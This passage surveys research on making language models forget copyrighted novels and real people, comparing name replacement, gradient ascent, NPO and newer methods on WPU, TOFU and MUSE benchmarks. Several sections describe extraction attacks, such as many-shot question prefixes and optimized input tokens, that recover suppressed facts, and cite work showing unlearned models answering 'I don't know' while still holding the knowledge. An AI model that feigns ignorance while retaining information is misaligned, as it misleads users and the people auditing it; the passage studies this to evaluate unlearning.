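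Qu and colleagues would have preferred the model to reply that the information is not available. A model retrained without the books would at least have known who wrote them.

When asked about magical sports, the model described "Quaffling", in which players hit a ball through a series of hoops. This invention looks like a remnant of the novels, in which Quidditch players score by throwing a ball called the Quaffle through hoops. Qu and colleagues present the answer as a success because it doesn't mention Harry Potter.

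### Keeping the name and changing the facts

Liu and colleagues address a narrower task, which they call targeted unlearning. The model should forget what a document says about a particular person but keep the document's other facts. For example, the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in Rantzau, and a model that has unlearned him should still be able to say that Rantzau is in Holstein. Name replacement suits this task because the programmer can choose which names to change.

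Their version rests on a causal model with three parts: the text so far, X, the next token, Y, and the facts about the target, E. In a simplified example, E contains only Wattenbach's year and place of birth. Its real value is (1819, Rantzau), but in an imaginary world where Wattenbach was somebody else it could be (1923, New York). These facts are the confounder, and the prediction without their influence is

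p(Y | do(X = x)) = Σₑ p(Y | X = x, E = e) p(e).

The notation do(X = x) means that somebody sets the text to x by hand, so the text is no longer evidence about the facts. The right-hand side averages the predictions under each possible set of facts e, weighted by p(e), the probability of those facts before anyone sees the text. An ordinary conditional probability would weight them by p(e | x) instead, so a text that mentioned 1819 would give more weight to the lives of people born in 1819.

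The original model can only make predictions from the facts it learned, so Liu and colleagues use what it learned about other people. Suppose the text so far is "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in 1819 in the town of". The procedure has three steps.

1. A program changes the name, which gives "Paul Marston was born in 1819 in the town of".
2. The original model reads the altered text after an instruction to complete a passage about Paul Marston, and computes a probability for every possible next token.
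3. Wherever the original document mentions Wattenbach, the program moves any probability on Marston's name back to Wattenbach's.

The instruction in step 2 helps because the altered passage still contains details of Wattenbach's life, which conflict with its new subject. Step 3 makes no difference to the birthplace, but it matters wherever the next word is the person's name. Liu and colleagues left out step 3 in a test that substituted Donald Trump for the actress Dany Robin. When asked for Robin's birth name, the resulting model replied, "Donald Trump's birth name is Donald John Trump".

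The program repeats the steps with 19 more names and averages the 20 sets of probabilities. Fine-tuning then trains a copy of the original model to match this average at every position in the document.

#### How "I don't know" emerges

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the question is where Wattenbach was born, and the original model's predictions are averaged over 20 substitute names. For each name, the model gives 50% probability to some town and 10% to "I", the first word of "I don't know". If every name leads to a different town, each town averages 2.5%, while "I" stays at 10% and becomes the most likely first word. If four of the names led to Berlin, Berlin would also average 10%, so a varied list of names works better.

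Liu and colleagues found this effect both in answers taken directly from the averaged predictions and in answers from the model they trained on those predictions. The training documents were Wikipedia pages, with no questions or refusals. The original method could not have passed on this uncertainty so directly, because its labels kept only the top token at each position.

In the formula, p(e) weights every real person equally, but in practice GPT-4 generated the names, including Siegfried Drescher, Amy Blackwood and Moshe Itzik, because lesser-known names made the forgetting more effective. The original model probably has few facts about any of them, so the average is mostly over guesses.

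### Forgetting a hundred real people

To test targeted unlearning, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called WPU (Wikipedia Person Unlearning). It has 100 real people as targets and three groups of questions:

- 476 forget questions about the targets
- 1,826 hard-retain questions about people, places and other subjects linked from the targets' Wikipedia pages
- 493 general-retain questions about well-known people

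The hard-retain questions test the kind of neighbouring knowledge that the WHP model lost.

GPT-4 wrote the questions, and the researchers kept a forget question only if Llama-2-7B chat could already answer it. This filter makes the test fairer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Confess What You Know* that training a model to forget things it never learned damages its other abilities. Llama-2-7B had probably learned only some of the detail in the Harry Potter novels, so training on all of their text may also have contributed to the WHP model's losses.

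The methods had to unlearn 2, 20 or 100 people at once. The table gives GPT-4's grades for answers to forget questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Original name replacement" is the researchers' reconstruction, which omits the reinforced model, so its scores are not those of the released WHP model.

| Method | Keeps the facts private | Gives a sensible answer | Says the information is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
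| Gradient ascent | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| NPO | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Original name replacement | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Liu and colleagues, one name | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Liu and colleagues, 20 names | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

Gradient ascent scores 0.69 in the last column although its answers are almost all nonsense, so GPT-4 seems to have counted some gibberish as an admission of ignorance. In these figures, most of the improvement in admitting ignorance comes from the new instruction and from changing the name back, since the version with one name includes both and already shows most of the improvement. Averaging mainly makes the answers more sensible. It reduced made-up answers more clearly when the model had to forget only two people.

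When asked about Benedetto Varchi, an Italian humanist, historian and poet, the model trained with gradient ascent repeated the letter V. The model trained with NPO described Pope Benedict XVI, and the one trained with the original name replacement described a Swiss-Italian mathematician. With one name, the new method still produced an invented Swiss-Italian physician, but with 20 names the model's answer was an apology that it could find no information about Varchi. The 20-name version also still answered correctly that the town of Montevarchi, which Varchi's page links to, had grown through wool and silk, while the one-name version gave wine as the reason.

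The new method achieved this without a retain set, though the model still lost some general knowledge. Simply instructing the model to act as if it did not know the person did worse on related knowledge. Given this instruction, Llama 2 refused to name Donald Trump's television show.

Liu and colleagues also tried to make the models reveal the facts. On a scale where 100 means the model outputs nothing correct, the simple instruction scored 83 in ordinary use. Its score fell to 5 when the researchers put up to 100 normally answered questions about other people before the real question. The method with 20 names scored 86 in ordinary use and 87 under this attack. Its score fell to 76 under another attack, which adds numbers to the model's input that are optimized to make it begin a helpful reply.

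The simple instruction only suppresses knowledge, because it leaves the weights unchanged. The fall to 76 suggests that training with 20 names also left some facts recoverable. The good result under the other attack doesn't show that the facts were removed, since the models learned about these people in pretraining and the researchers had no retrained model for comparison.

### Invented authors and a statistical test

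TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, does provide a retrained model, made by repeating the fine-tuning without the authors in the forget set. Liu and colleagues also tested their method on TOFU, including a version in which the model must forget 10% of the authors.

The researchers had to adapt name replacement for book titles, because anyone can guess that *Shale Stories* has something to do with shale, and a model should still be able to guess it after unlearning. GPT-4 therefore supplied substitutes with similar meanings, such as *Slate Tales*. The model being trained also had to become less likely to complete the authors' names and titles. To train it to do this, the researchers changed the first part of a name and recorded what the original model predicted for the rest.

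TOFU's main score, Forget Quality, starts with a ratio for each question. This is the average probability of several wrong answers with a similar sentence structure, divided by the probability of a reworded correct answer, with both adjusted for length. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the retrained model's. It yields a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Liu and colleagues treat a p-value of 0.05 or less as a failure.

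When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, most methods failed, including the reconstruction of the original name replacement method. Both new versions passed, and the version with one name matched the retrained model more closely than the version with 20. The results are somewhat optimistic for every method, because the researchers tested each model after every pass through the data and reported the best result.

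The result with 20 names shows that using more names reduces inventions but makes the model match the retrained one less closely. Averaging makes the right answer and the wrong ones about equally likely, so many of the ratios are close to 1. The retrained model has more extreme ratios, because a model that was never trained on text about an author still gives some answers much higher probabilities than others. Removing knowledge doesn't require matching the retrained model's confident guesses. However, unusually even probabilities for answers about one author may reveal that somebody made the model forget that author.

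Passing the test doesn't prove removal either. *GUARD* (2025) describes a method that restricts a model's output during generation, without fine-tuning the model. On all three of the main models tested, it achieved the best Forget Quality of the methods compared at forgetting 1% of TOFU. Because this method leaves the weights unchanged, a high Forget Quality score is weak evidence that knowledge has been removed from them.

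### From a short article to a novel

Each WPU document covers one person, and the average length is about 1,110 tokens. The Harry Potter forget set is some 2,800 times as long. WPU also excludes targets as well known as Harry Potter, because Liu and colleagues left out anyone whose Wikipedia page had 2,000 or more views a month. They explain that knowledge of famous people appears in many documents and involves many other subjects, so removing it would damage the model.

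Liu and colleagues' causal model assumes that a text names the person before giving facts about them. Most sentences on Wikipedia do, but "Germany is the birth country of" gives the fact before the name "Wattenbach". They suggest rewriting such documents in Wikipedia's style before unlearning. Novels often give facts before names too. One of Eldan and Russinovich's examples describes a boy with a scar on his forehead and stops at "His name was". Rewriting the novels as encyclopedia articles might help remove knowledge of the story, but the model would then train on text without the novels' own wording, which is what a publisher mainly wants removed.

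The causal model also holds all other facts fixed. This is reasonable for Wattenbach, since Rantzau would be in Holstein even if he had been born elsewhere. But many facts about Hermione are also facts about Harry. If hers stay fixed while his change, the language model can still infer Harry's story from hers. If the facts about all the characters change together, E has to describe their shared history, including friendships, marriages and feuds. A set of 20 unrelated people doesn't provide 20 alternative versions of that history. The instruction to complete a passage about one person also has no obvious equivalent for a chapter with a dozen characters.

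Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, measured how closely the contents of the novels are connected. They linked characters, places, objects and events that appear in the same chapters and found 35,922 links among 1,296 items, or about 55 links per item. They then gave every test prompt an entanglement score. Each main character named in the prompt adds 1 to the score, and the contribution of any other item shrinks by 15% for each link between it and the nearest main character.

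They applied name replacement and a form of gradient ascent to four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights, using Harry Potter and a set of US senators. Before unlearning, the models recalled more facts on prompts with higher scores, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. Name replacement lowered the correlations to between 0.16 and 0.33. Gradient ascent made them negative, between −0.14 and −0.25, because recall fell most for the most connected facts.

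The researchers then reworded prompts to change their scores while keeping the same question. After name replacement, raising the scores of low-scoring prompts increased correct recall from 11% to 69%. Shah and colleagues conclude that name replacement suppresses the output but leaves the routes to the facts intact. That is plausible, but the rewording raised scores by naming more characters and things, which also gives the model more information to work with. People also discuss well-connected facts more online, so a model retrained without the books might show a similar pattern. The results are consistent with suppression but don't rule out partial removal.

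Newer methods attempt entity-level unlearning, which means making a model forget everything about a person or thing. *FAME* (2025) contrasts this with instance-level unlearning, which removes particular facts, such as someone's contact details, and leaves other facts about the person in place. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) notes that earlier work found many methods meant for whole entities still behave like instance-level unlearning, and that their success depends heavily on the quality of the forget set.

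One newer method applies the idea behind name replacement to hidden states. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model so that its hidden states for the target resemble those for unknown entities. The forget set contains only passages that name the target, and the paper acknowledges that this can miss indirect references. A novel has many of these, including whole pages where Harry is only "he".

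Tests in this area are also much simpler than removing a book with many characters. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) covers 100 entities from one benchmark and 20 from TOFU, but its main experiments remove only one entity from each fresh copy of the model. Averages over such experiments don't show what would happen if Harry, Ron, Hermione and Hogwarts were removed together from the same model.

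### Is "I don't know" an honest answer?

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, propose a standard of honesty for unlearned models. A model should admit that it doesn't know forgotten material, and give the same reply if asked again. It should stay as useful and honest as before on everything else. They consider it dishonest to replace facts with plausible alternatives, as Eldan and Russinovich did, even if the original facts are gone, because an invented answer misleads people more than an admission of ignorance. They did not test name replacement; their experiments used other methods and a benchmark of hazardous biology knowledge.

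One method trained a model to answer "I don't know". The model often did so, but it still chose the right answers to multiple-choice questions on the same material. The method had only suppressed the knowledge, and the refusals hid the fact that it remained. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) likewise found that methods based on refusal were less resistant to attempts to extract knowledge than methods based on preference training, which include NPO.

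Gu and colleagues also added "I don't know" as a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions. Models unlearned with gradient ascent and related methods often chose it, but they chose the fifth option about as often when it read "I like the weather in California", because they had learned to avoid the first four positions. When the researchers shuffled the options, a model trained with NPO chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 18%, both close to the 20% expected from guessing.

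The researchers' own method, ReVa, adjusts a model after unlearning by pushing the hidden states for forgotten material towards a pattern taken from questions the model had refused. The comparison below starts from a model unlearned with RMU, which scrambles the hidden states for the forget set.

| Training after RMU | Refused the first time | Refused both times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 0.2% |
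| Answering "I don't know" | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |

ReVa made refusals more stable in conversation, but the model chose "I don't know" on only 7% of the multiple-choice questions. Gu and colleagues did not test whether further training would bring the knowledge back, so the model could still have it even when it consistently refuses to answer. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) therefore uses separate parts of the loss to train forgetting and refusal in models that handle both images and text.

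Training a model to refuse questions about one topic can also affect its answers about related topics. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tested a model trained to answer "No idea" to questions about selected historical topics. In 4.2% of 4,000 answers about related topics it was meant to retain, the model wrongly refused or repeated refusal words over and over. The rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions and 9.0% for questions on topics related to the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland.

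The admissions that Liu and colleagues obtained are somewhat better evidence of forgetting than trained refusals, because their method never taught the model to refuse. But it did train the model to be undecided in passages about the target, which it could learn while keeping the facts in its weights. The follow-up questions that Gu and colleagues used would show whether the admissions are stable, but only stronger tests could show whether the facts are gone.

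## How forgetting is scored

Eldan and Russinovich had no retrained model to compare theirs with, so they measured forgetting with a score called Familiarity, which is based on how a model continues prompts. Lee and colleagues later built a benchmark around a retrained model, with separate scores for a book's wording, content and statistical trace. An unlearned model can seem to have forgotten a book almost completely on one of these measures while scoring nearly the same as before on another.

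### Grading what a model writes

To build the Familiarity test, Eldan and Russinovich drew 300 passages of 300 words at random from the books and gave them to GPT-4. For each passage, GPT-4 wrote the opening of a sentence and listed the references to the books in that opening. Some openings name the main characters, while others only hint faintly at the books, such as by mentioning a three-headed dog. In one, a wizard stranded in London raises his wand to call a form of transport, and the text stops just before naming the Knight Bus.

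The model under test continues all 300 openings. GPT-4 then checks each continuation for references that weren't in the opening, and grades it.

| Grade | What the continuation adds | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A name or detail unique to the books | 1 |
| 2 | A typical theme, such as wizards, that nothing in the opening suggested | 0.2 |
| 1 | Something that could be a lucky guess | 0 |
| 0 | No sign of familiarity | 0 |

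Eldan and Russinovich state only that a grade of 3 counts five times as much as a grade of 2. The weights in the table are the ones that Lynch and colleagues used when they repeated the test. If n₃ and n₂ are the numbers of 3s and 2s among N continuations, then

Familiarity = (n₃ + 0.2·n₂) / N.

A model that added a unique detail every time would score 1. The original Llama-2-7B chat model scored 0.290, equivalent under this formula to 87 such details in 300 continuations. Even a model that knows the series well will often continue a sentence in ordinary English.

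For a second version of the score, Eldan and Russinovich adapted 30 of the openings so that the next token would show whether the model knew the books. They sorted the likely tokens by hand into generic ones and ones specific to Harry Potter, such as "magic" after "Harry Potter studies". The score is the total probability the model gives to the specific tokens, averaged over the 30 openings. It can detect knowledge that no longer appears in the most likely continuation, and it doesn't depend on GPT-4's grades.

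### The WHP model's scores

Both versions of Familiarity fell steeply during the unlearning run.

| Updates | Score from continuations | Score from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.290 | 0.244 |
| 20 | 0.040 | 0.062 |
| 40 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| 60 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| 80 | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 120 | 0.007 | 0.006 |

With 300 openings, a score of 0.007 means that about two continuations contained a unique detail, or about ten contained a typical theme. The first 20 updates cut the continuation-based score by 86%.

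Some associations lasted much longer than the averages suggest. After 60 updates, the model still gave "magic" a probability of 18% after "Harry Potter studies", and it gave the first piece of "forehead" 36% in the sentence about Harry's scar. By 120 updates "magic" had gone, but "forehead" was still at 19%. Averaged over 30 openings, that contributes 0.006, so this one opening could account for the entire final score. At 60 updates, the two openings should together contribute about 0.018, but the published average is 0.012, so the researchers may not have counted both words as specific to Harry Potter.

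The model lost little general ability over the same 120 updates. Its scores on the seven common benchmarks fell by between 0.006 (WinoGrande) and 0.026 (ARC-Challenge). The benchmark results that Eldan and Russinovich give for their finished model are identical to those after 80 updates, by which point the score from continuations had stopped falling.

Eldan and Russinovich also looked for leaks and found a few, including the answer that placed Hogwarts in another series. Given a sentence about the wizarding world's insult for people with non-magical parents, the unlearned model answered "Mudblood", just as the original model did. They argue that these answers reflect only the kind of information found on Wikipedia. If so, "Mudblood" may not be a failure, since a model retrained without the books might give the same answer. But a retrained model would place Hogwarts in the correct series.

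Eldan and Russinovich used GPT-4's grades to guide their search for good settings, but they found the grades inaccurate enough that they read the final model's continuations themselves. They don't say how often GPT-4 was wrong, or whether their own reading changed the published scores.

### Why others measured a higher score

Lynch and colleagues ran the Familiarity test on the released WHP model and got about 0.09, roughly 13 times the 0.007 that Eldan and Russinovich published. The 0.09 was 77% below the original model's score, which must therefore have been about 0.39, whereas Eldan and Russinovich's figures give a drop of 98%.

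Lynch and colleagues don't explain the difference. Even 20 updates lowered the score to 0.040, so the number of updates can't be the cause unless the released model came from a much earlier stage than the results suggest. The length of the continuations is also an unlikely cause, because Lynch and colleagues let the models write only 20 tokens, which leaves little room for references to the books.

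The grader is a more likely cause of the higher scores. Lynch and colleagues used a newer version of GPT-4 and didn't report checking its grades by hand. Their scores were higher for both models by similar amounts, about 0.10 for the original and 0.08 for the WHP model. A more lenient grader could have this effect if it gave undeserved points to both models at about the same rate. Adding 0.08 over 300 continuations would take about 25 undeserved 3s, or 125 undeserved 2s.

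One of their examples shows how a grader that applied the instructions loosely could give an undeserved 2. In the opening, Ron accidentally casts a spell, and the WHP model continues with a portal that appears in the living room. Portals are typical of fantasy, but the opening already mentions a spell, so under the instructions the theme alone shouldn't earn a 2. It is also possible that the newer GPT-4 was better at spotting real references, in which case 0.09 is closer to the truth. Having both graders mark the same continuations would show which explanation is right.

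Until someone does that, it is safest to compare Familiarity scores only within a single paper. Neither paper gives the score of a retrained model, so readers can't tell whether scores of 0.007 and 0.09 are above or below what perfect unlearning would produce.

### Avoiding the words

Lynch and colleagues' more basic objection is that Familiarity is biased toward name replacement. A model earns a high score by writing terms specific to Harry Potter, and name replacement trains it not to write them. A model that knew the whole story but had learned to avoid these terms would score close to zero. The test openings also come from the same novels as the training text.

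A low familiarity score reveals little, as two of the WHP model's answers show. The model called the wizards' transport in London the "Magic Express" instead of the "Knight Bus". In another prompt, the characters stop in Diagon Alley at an imposing building run by goblins. The original model gave a 76% probability to the first piece of "Gringotts", the wizards' bank. After 120 updates, this had fallen to zero, and the most likely next word was "Academy", at 25%. A school makes little sense there. The word probably comes from the dictionary of substitutes used in training, which replaced "Hogwarts" with "Mystic Academy". Both answers would count as complete successes on the familiarity measure because neither contains a name from the books.

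The objection doesn't prove that the knowledge survived. A model that had lost the books wouldn't use their vocabulary either, so a low score is necessary for removal but not sufficient. Lynch and colleagues also tested the models on trivia questions that can be answered with just the letter A or B, where the gap between the WHP model and the original was much smaller.

Eldan and Russinovich warned that their tests could miss less common ways of extracting information. They compared checking whether a model has forgotten something to jailbreaking, and released their model so that others could try to break it.

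### A benchmark with a retrained model

Lee and colleagues chose scores to reflect what a book's owner and a model's developer each care about. For the owner, they score wording, content and trace. For the developer, they test whether the model keeps its other knowledge and whether the method still works with larger forget sets and successive requests.

In the Harry Potter part of the benchmark, called Books, Lee and colleagues split the text of the novels into a forget set of about 1.1 million tokens and a holdout set of 0.6 million, which no model trains on. The original and retrained models both start from ICLM-7B and train on the fan wiki, but only the original trains on the forget set, for five passes.

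#### Wording and knowledge

The score for wording is VerbMem. The software gives the model the first l tokens of a passage x and compares what it writes next with the real continuation:

VerbMem = average over passages x of ROUGE(f(x₁…x_l), x_{l+1}…),

where f(…) is the model's output. The score for knowledge, KnowMem, makes the same comparison between the model's answer to a question q and the correct answer a:

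KnowMem = average over questions of ROUGE(f(q), a).

ROUGE here means ROUGE-L, a measure that researchers first used to grade automatic summaries. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. If that series has L words and the two texts have m and n words, the score is 2L/(m + n). Lee and colleagues multiply the score by 100.

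#### The trace of training

The third score, PrivLeak, is based on an existing test for whether a model was trained on a given text. The test uses the lowest probabilities that the model gave to tokens in the text. If even those are fairly high, the model was probably trained on it.

Lee and colleagues run this test on the forget set and the holdout set and compute a number called the AUC. In their version, it is the chance that a random passage from the forget set looks less familiar to the model than a random passage from the holdout set. An AUC near 0 means that the forget set always looks more familiar, which gives away the training. For a retrained model the AUC should be about 0.5, since the model has trained on neither set. The score is then

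PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model.

For example, if the retrained model's AUC is 0.5 and the unlearned model's is 0.3, PrivLeak is −40%. A negative score means some trace of the forget set remains. A positive score means the model predicts the forget set less well than text it never trained on, which also reveals that somebody has tampered with the model. Lee and colleagues count scores between −5% and 5% as a pass.

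### Losing the wording and keeping the knowledge

The table shows the Books results for several of the eight methods. The last column gives KnowMem for questions about the wiki, which the model should still be able to answer.

| Model | VerbMem | KnowMem | PrivLeak | Wiki questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5% | 66.9 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0% | 74.5 |
| "WHP" | 18.0 | 55.7 | 56.5% | 63.6 |
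| Task vector | 99.7 | 52.4 | −57.5% | 64.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | −25.0% | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | −24.3% | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, wiki predictions held steady | 16.0 | 21.9 | −40.2% | 37.2 |
| NPO, wiki predictions held steady | 17.0 | 25.0 | −43.5% | 44.6 |

The retrained model makes it possible to calculate how much of the novels' effect on a score is left after unlearning:

share remaining = (unlearned − retrained) / (original − retrained).

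For "WHP", the share of the wording that remains is (18.0 − 14.3)/(99.8 − 14.3), or about 4%. The share of the knowledge that remains is (55.7 − 28.9)/(59.4 − 28.9), or about 88%.

The gap is too large to be explained by the benchmark's particular selection of questions. Lee and colleagues resampled the test items thousands of times to get 95% confidence intervals. On KnowMem, the interval for "WHP" runs from 48.6 to 62.8. It overlaps heavily with the original model's interval and lies well above the top of the retrained model's, which is 35.7. These intervals don't account for chance differences between training runs, because Lee and colleagues report only one run of each method.

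The 88% does not apply to the released WHP model, because the benchmark's "WHP" only compares two models' predictions and leaves out name replacement. The benchmark's formula also differs from Eldan and Russinovich's. It subtracts probabilities instead of logits, has no ReLU, and uses a multiplier α of 256 on Books, compared with their 5. With α that large, a token whose probability rises by 0.4 percentage points after further training on the novels loses 100 points, so the model can hardly recite a passage.

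The knowledge probably survived because that further training used running text. Such training raises the probability of the next word in a passage, but not necessarily that of a short answer after a question, in which case there is no such increase to subtract. On the benchmark's BBC news articles, however, the same procedure lowered KnowMem from 63.9 to 21.2, below the retrained model's 33.1. It also lowered the score on the articles the model was supposed to keep, from 55.2 to 28.3.

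Unlearning can also remove knowledge but leave the wording intact. The task vector method trains the model further on the forget set, measures how the weights change, and subtracts that change from the original weights. On Books, it removed about a quarter of the excess knowledge and none of the wording, though the confidence intervals are wide enough that the loss of knowledge may not be real.

The positive PrivLeak score for "WHP" fits the same explanation. The subtraction lowers the probability of passages in the forget set so much that the model rates them as less likely than holdout passages from the same novels. Someone with access to the probabilities could work out which passages the developer had tried to suppress.

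### Why zero is a bad score

Models unlearned with gradient ascent and NPO score zero on wording and knowledge. Lee and colleagues count these scores as meeting their criteria, even though the retrained model scores higher on both. A model scores zero only if it writes nothing or writes text that shares no words with the novel.

Both models also scored zero on the wiki, so they had lost the ability to answer questions in general. One pass through the forget set, about 17 updates, was enough to cause this. Their scores on the novels therefore can't show whether they lost their knowledge of the books or only the ability to express anything.

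PrivLeak can still be used on these models, because it relies on probabilities and doesn't need sensible answers. It was about −25% for both, compared with −57.5% for the original. Both ruined models still tended to give higher probabilities to the forget set than to other passages from the same novels. Some trace of the training had survived in the weights even though the models could no longer produce a useful sentence, which is hard to reconcile with removal.

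Two gentler versions came closer to the retrained model. They add a term to the loss that keeps the model's predictions on some of the wiki text close to the original model's. The NPO version scored 17.0 for wording and 25.0 for knowledge, compared with 14.3 and 28.9 for the retrained model. Those two scores fit removal better than any of the other seven methods' scores, but its score on the wiki questions fell by a third, so part of the apparent forgetting could be a general loss of knowledge about Harry Potter. Its PrivLeak of −43.5% also shows that most of the trace remained.

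Real removal requests would make these side effects worse. When Lee and colleagues increased the news forget set from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, gradient ascent, NPO and their variants did more damage to the knowledge the model should have kept. The damage also grew when they made a model unlearn four batches of articles one after another. A publisher with many novels could require both large and repeated removals.

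### What word overlap measures

VerbMem is a sensible way to score recitation, because recitation depends on the exact words and their order. Overlap is a poorer measure of knowledge, as the made-up answers below show. They respond to one of the benchmark's questions, about what Aunt Petunia tells her son, for which the correct answer is "There's more in the frying pan".

| Model's answer | Words shared in order | Score |
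|---|---|---|
| There's more in the frying pan | 6 | 100 |
| There's more in the cupboard | 4 | 73 |
| He can have a second helping | 0 | 0 |

The second answer scores 73 even though it is wrong, while the third scores 0 despite getting the meaning right. An unlearning method that only made a model paraphrase could therefore lower KnowMem without removing any knowledge from the model.

The way the questions were written adds to this problem. GPT-4o wrote them from 2,048-token excerpts, with instructions to copy each answer character by character from the text. Lee and colleagues threw out any answer that didn't appear there word for word, to make sure that each question tested the training text and not common knowledge. As a result, many questions are about small details of a scene. Someone who had read a good summary of the series might know who Aunt Petunia is and what happens to Harry,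 but not what she says about a frying pan. KnowMem is therefore partly another test of wording, and a model with a low score may still know the plot and characters.

If the correct answers are phrases from the novels, a model that still gives them is reproducing short pieces of the novels' wording. The 4% for "WHP" describes how well the model continues passages, so it doesn't show that the model has lost 96% of the wording.

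All three scores also depend on the model's outputs, whether text or probabilities. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't check whether someone could recover the information from the hidden states.

### Memorizing a text and learning its facts

The original model in Books learned the novels unusually, from five passes over the text at the end of its training. A commercial model is trained on a famous novel much earlier, among a huge amount of other text, and also learns about it from reviews, summaries and fan pages. The difference matters because, depending on how it is trained, a model can memorize a text but learn few of the facts in it.

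For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent about 100 events and write a structured fact sheet for each. From each sheet, GPT-4o then wrote news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. It also wrote questions about the events, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-4o couldn't answer without seeing the document, so that a model could not already know the answers from pretraining.

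They then trained several Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text. They tested for memorized wording by checking whether a model could produce the last 50 tokens of a document exactly, and for facts by using multiple-choice questions with four options.

Early in training, the models got better at predicting both the documents they had seen and other documents about the same events. With more repetition, they began to recite the training documents but got worse at predicting the others. When the researchers raised the share of invented text to 50% or 100%, the models began reciting without a visible period of broader learning first.

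Surprisingly, training on the fact sheets improved the multiple-choice answers least, even though they state the facts most plainly and the models memorized them fastest. Training on varied documents about the same events helped most. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that language models learn facts better from different descriptions than from one concise list. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because there were far fewer fact sheets than documents, so the models saw each sheet many more times.

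In one experiment, the researchers left a third of the events out of training. The models still improved on questions about those events almost as much as on questions about the events they had trained on. Some of the improvement must therefore come from learning what kind of people, places and plots GPT-4o tends to invent, so a gain on a question-answering test doesn't always mean that a model has stored a new fact.

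The training in Books looks more like the conditions that favour recitation. The novels made up most of the training text, and the model saw them five times. It could recite them almost perfectly, with a VerbMem of 99.8, but scored only 59.4 on questions about them. Llama-2-7B probably had the opposite balance, with limited recall of the wording and broad knowledge from many sources. A method that stops the first kind of model from reciting may have little effect on the second. Kirchenbauer and colleagues did not test unlearning, but they propose using their invented events for it.

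They also distinguish a third kind of memory, for style, in which a model reproduces the form and recurring phrases of its training text with different content. The familiarity score captures a little of this because it gives points for typical themes. The MUSE scores include nothing similar, so they would not show whether a model that had forgotten the plot of Harry Potter could still write a convincing imitation.

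### The best scores in 2026

Three methods published in 2026 show how much results on Books have changed. The EvoMU paper reports the same scores for the original and retrained models as the GROM paper. The attention smoothing paper reports different scores for these models, so the table includes both sets.

| Model | VerbMem | KnowMem | PrivLeak | Wiki questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, for EvoMU and GROM | 99.6 | 58.3 | −56.3% | 67.0 |
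| Retrained, for EvoMU and GROM | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0% | 74.5 |
| EvoMU | 0.0 | 7.3 | −27.3% | 53.6 |
| GROM | 2.4 | 36.9 | −0.2% | 65.6 |
| Original, for attention smoothing | 99.7 | 47.1 | −57.3% | 69.1 |
| Retrained, for attention smoothing | 14.4 | 30.3 | 0% | 68.7 |
| Attention smoothing | 5.3 | 28.6 | −51.0% | 62.5 |

*EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) uses a small language model to write unlearning losses as code. The program trains a model with each loss, scores the result, and prompts the language model to improve the best candidates, for a total of 65 losses per run. The winning loss for Books reduced recitation to zero and left the model much more useful than gradient ascent did. But the model's KnowMem score fell far below the retrained model's, and its wiki score dropped by 13 points, so the method removed more than the novels had added. Choosing losses by their scores also favours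 ones that suit the particular test. A loss that *EvoMU* found for TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, left VerbMem at 40.0 on Books.

Attention smoothing changes the part of a language model that sets how much weight each earlier word gets. Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, made a teacher model by spreading this weight more evenly. In their tests, this made the teacher much less certain of facts but did less harm to grammatical words such as "is" and "the". They then trained the original model to match the teacher on the forget set. The resulting model scored 28.6 on KnowMem, close to the retrained model's 30.3, and kept most of its knowledge of the wiki. Judged by its answers, this is close to removal, but PrivLeak only moved from −57.3% to −51.0%, so nearly all of the statistical trace remained.

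*GROM* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) calculates a single change to the weights of a few late layers, without any training. The change is meant to preserve the model's output on the retain set and make the correct next token less likely on the forget set. It mainly targets tokens that are more common in the novels than in the wiki, a statistical counterpart to Eldan and Russinovich's dictionary of anchor terms. The edit takes about 20 seconds on one GPU, and recitation stayed low with the weights stored at 4-bit precision. GROM was the best method in the paper's comparison and the only one of these three to pass on PrivLeak. However, about 27% of the excess knowledge remained, by the same calculation that gave 88% for "WHP".

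None of the three matches the retrained model on every score. They are also hard to compare with older methods because results vary so much with the settings. Lee and colleagues tested a version of NPO that also trains on wiki text, and it scored 0.0 for wording and 22.8 on the wiki questions. Zare Zade and colleagues got 53.2 and 61.4 with the same combination. The first run destroyed much of the model, while the second left it able to recite long stretches of the novels.

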